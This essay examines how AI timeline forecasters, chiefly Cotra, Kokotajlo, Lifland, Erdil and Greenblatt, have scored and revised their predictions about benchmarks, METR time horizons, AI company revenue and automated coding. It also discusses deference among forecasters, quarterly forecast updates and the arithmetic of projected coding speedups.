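Cotra has scored her own forecasts more regularly than most forecasters. In December 2024 she registered forecasts for the end of 2025, and in January 2026 she reported the results on Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark and far too low on revenue. She expected the leading AI companies to reach an annualised $17 billion, and they reached $30.5 billion. Her revenue forecast may have been low partly because the survey's starting figure was $4.5 billion, which a friend thought should have been $6.4 billion.

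She then forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. She raised her guess to over 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

That is a large revision for one measurement with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Greenblatt's forecast after GPT-5, a doubling every 170 days, implied about 7.5 hours at that point, which is also within the interval. Cotra, who did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, gave more weight to the model solving 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and to agents that had written a browser and a compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months. Reaching 100 hours from 12 in ten months still requires a doubling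 every 3.3 months, faster than the recent trend.

Her median for annualised revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. By July, Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion. If that holds, her median will again have been too low, but the result will be within her stated range.

### The 2023 exchange as a test

In 2023 Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated their timelines in writing. Kokotajlo expected AGI in 2027, while Erdil thought it would take about 40 years to automate all remote work. About a year later they revisited the debate.

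Erdil's specific predictions did worst. He had suggested that AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years and that a single AI company might earn $30 billion a year in ten. AI won gold in 2025, and Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026. Erdil shortened his estimate from 40 years to 30. He said he had not halved it because AI's ability to act independently over long periods was still improving at the old rate. Forecasters can reasonably revise less when a surprise doesn't concern what they think is the main obstacle. But METR's time horizons, the best measure of that obstacle, have since grown almost twice as fast as before, which weakens the argument for a small revision.

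Kokotajlo had described a 2024 in which AI advanced faster than it actually did. When a reviewer pointed this out, he replied that the scenario was a thought experiment and had never been his median forecast. Readers can't score a scenario as a forecast unless they know how likely its author thought it was.

Cotra had expected AI agents to take until 2026 to master a set of new tests, but they were progressing about twice as fast. One reader objected that in a recent evaluation on a cybersecurity test, nearly all the tasks that had taken the fastest human team over 40 minutes remained unsolved by any model. Cotra had also expected assistants that could book flights and restaurants, but they hadn't appeared. She had made the same mistake in her 2020 forecast.

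Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed that the missing assistants were evidence for later dates but disagreed about how strong it was. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio. If superintelligence in 2027 would almost certainly have meant working assistants in 2024, their absence is strong evidence against that date. Kokotajlo had expected the assistants only a year or two before superintelligence, so he considered their absence weak evidence. Cotra said that if the assistants had arrived along with the fast benchmark progress, her timelines would have matched his.

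Her forecasts for 2025 were then too high on benchmarks and too low on revenue, the reverse of her earlier errors. She may have overcorrected each time.

### Deference and the crowd

After the exchange, Greenblatt moved about halfway towards Kokotajlo's view. Cotra wrote that she now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood, because they knew the arguments and used AI every day. Kokotajlo lengthened one of his main inputs in August 2026, partly out of respect for Greenblatt and Lifland. Each decision is defensible, but agreement among the four is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be.

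Social pressure can also push forecasters away from a good estimate. After Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, several forecasters, including some who usually expect AI sooner than she does, told her it seemed a bit high. Within weeks she thought 10% was about right again.

A forecaster who moves towards the consensus also has to choose which consensus, because published estimates differ widely. An essay published by Epoch AI gives its author's median estimate for the automation of remote work as about 20 years. It compares this with Dario Amodei's estimate of two or three years to AI that surpasses almost everyone, and with the view of economists who think transformative AI may take more than a century. The general mood is an even worse guide. Wiblin recalls that it was gloomy in October 2025 and euphoric by December, while the capabilities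 index he trusts most had risen steadily since late 2024.

### Published versions and regular updates

The AI Futures Project plans to publish new forecasts every quarter, though its update for the second quarter of 2026 slipped to August. A schedule makes forecasters report even when little has changed, as in August, so readers don't hear only about large revisions. Because the forecasting model is public, the forecasters can also show which changes come from the code. In August they added the time it takes to train an AI model after a software improvement, which slows takeoff. They also replaced an assumption that AI was not yet speeding up research, because that assumption would have made the dates too early.

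Neither practice prevents forecasters from choosing inputs that give the answer they expect. The project said that this may have happened unconsciously, although those choosing the inputs tried not to look at the results. Kokotajlo supplied the inputs for all three of his methods after he had already published a median of mid-2028, so it is only slightly reassuring that they gave almost the same date.

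The simplest method, based on how much AI speeds up coding, gives dates about two years apart depending on the current speedup assumed. Kokotajlo assumed that AI now makes engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. If the current speedup is 1.04, his rough lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

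Lifland deliberately moves his forecast away from the model's. In 2025 the project's model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, and he chose 2030 to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify. He now thinks 2030 is more accurate. The third author, Brendan Halstead, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% for similar reasons.

Greenblatt acknowledges that such judgements are unstable. In the discussion of the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, he placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked his numbers and found he was close to Lifland on both milestones. He thinks precise percentages are still slightly better than rounded ones, but a change of a few points in his estimates may reflect only another week's thought.

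Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and see the same evidence, but they still disagree by about as many years as before, even though Kokotajlo's date for AI that surpasses top experts is now less than two and a half years away. When a reader asked which milestones would settle the difference, Lifland called the situation somewhat concerning, and Kokotajlo said they should discuss it more. Another reader preferred that they keep separate views until one clearly predicts better.

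Coding speedup could provide such a test if anyone could measure it well. Kokotajlo's numbers imply a speedup of about 6.3-fold by August 2027, while a forecaster who expects the extra speed to double every seven months would predict 4.3-fold. But today's estimates range from 1.04-fold, the low end of a METR study, to the 4-fold reported by Anthropic's staff. That range is wider than the difference between the two predictions.
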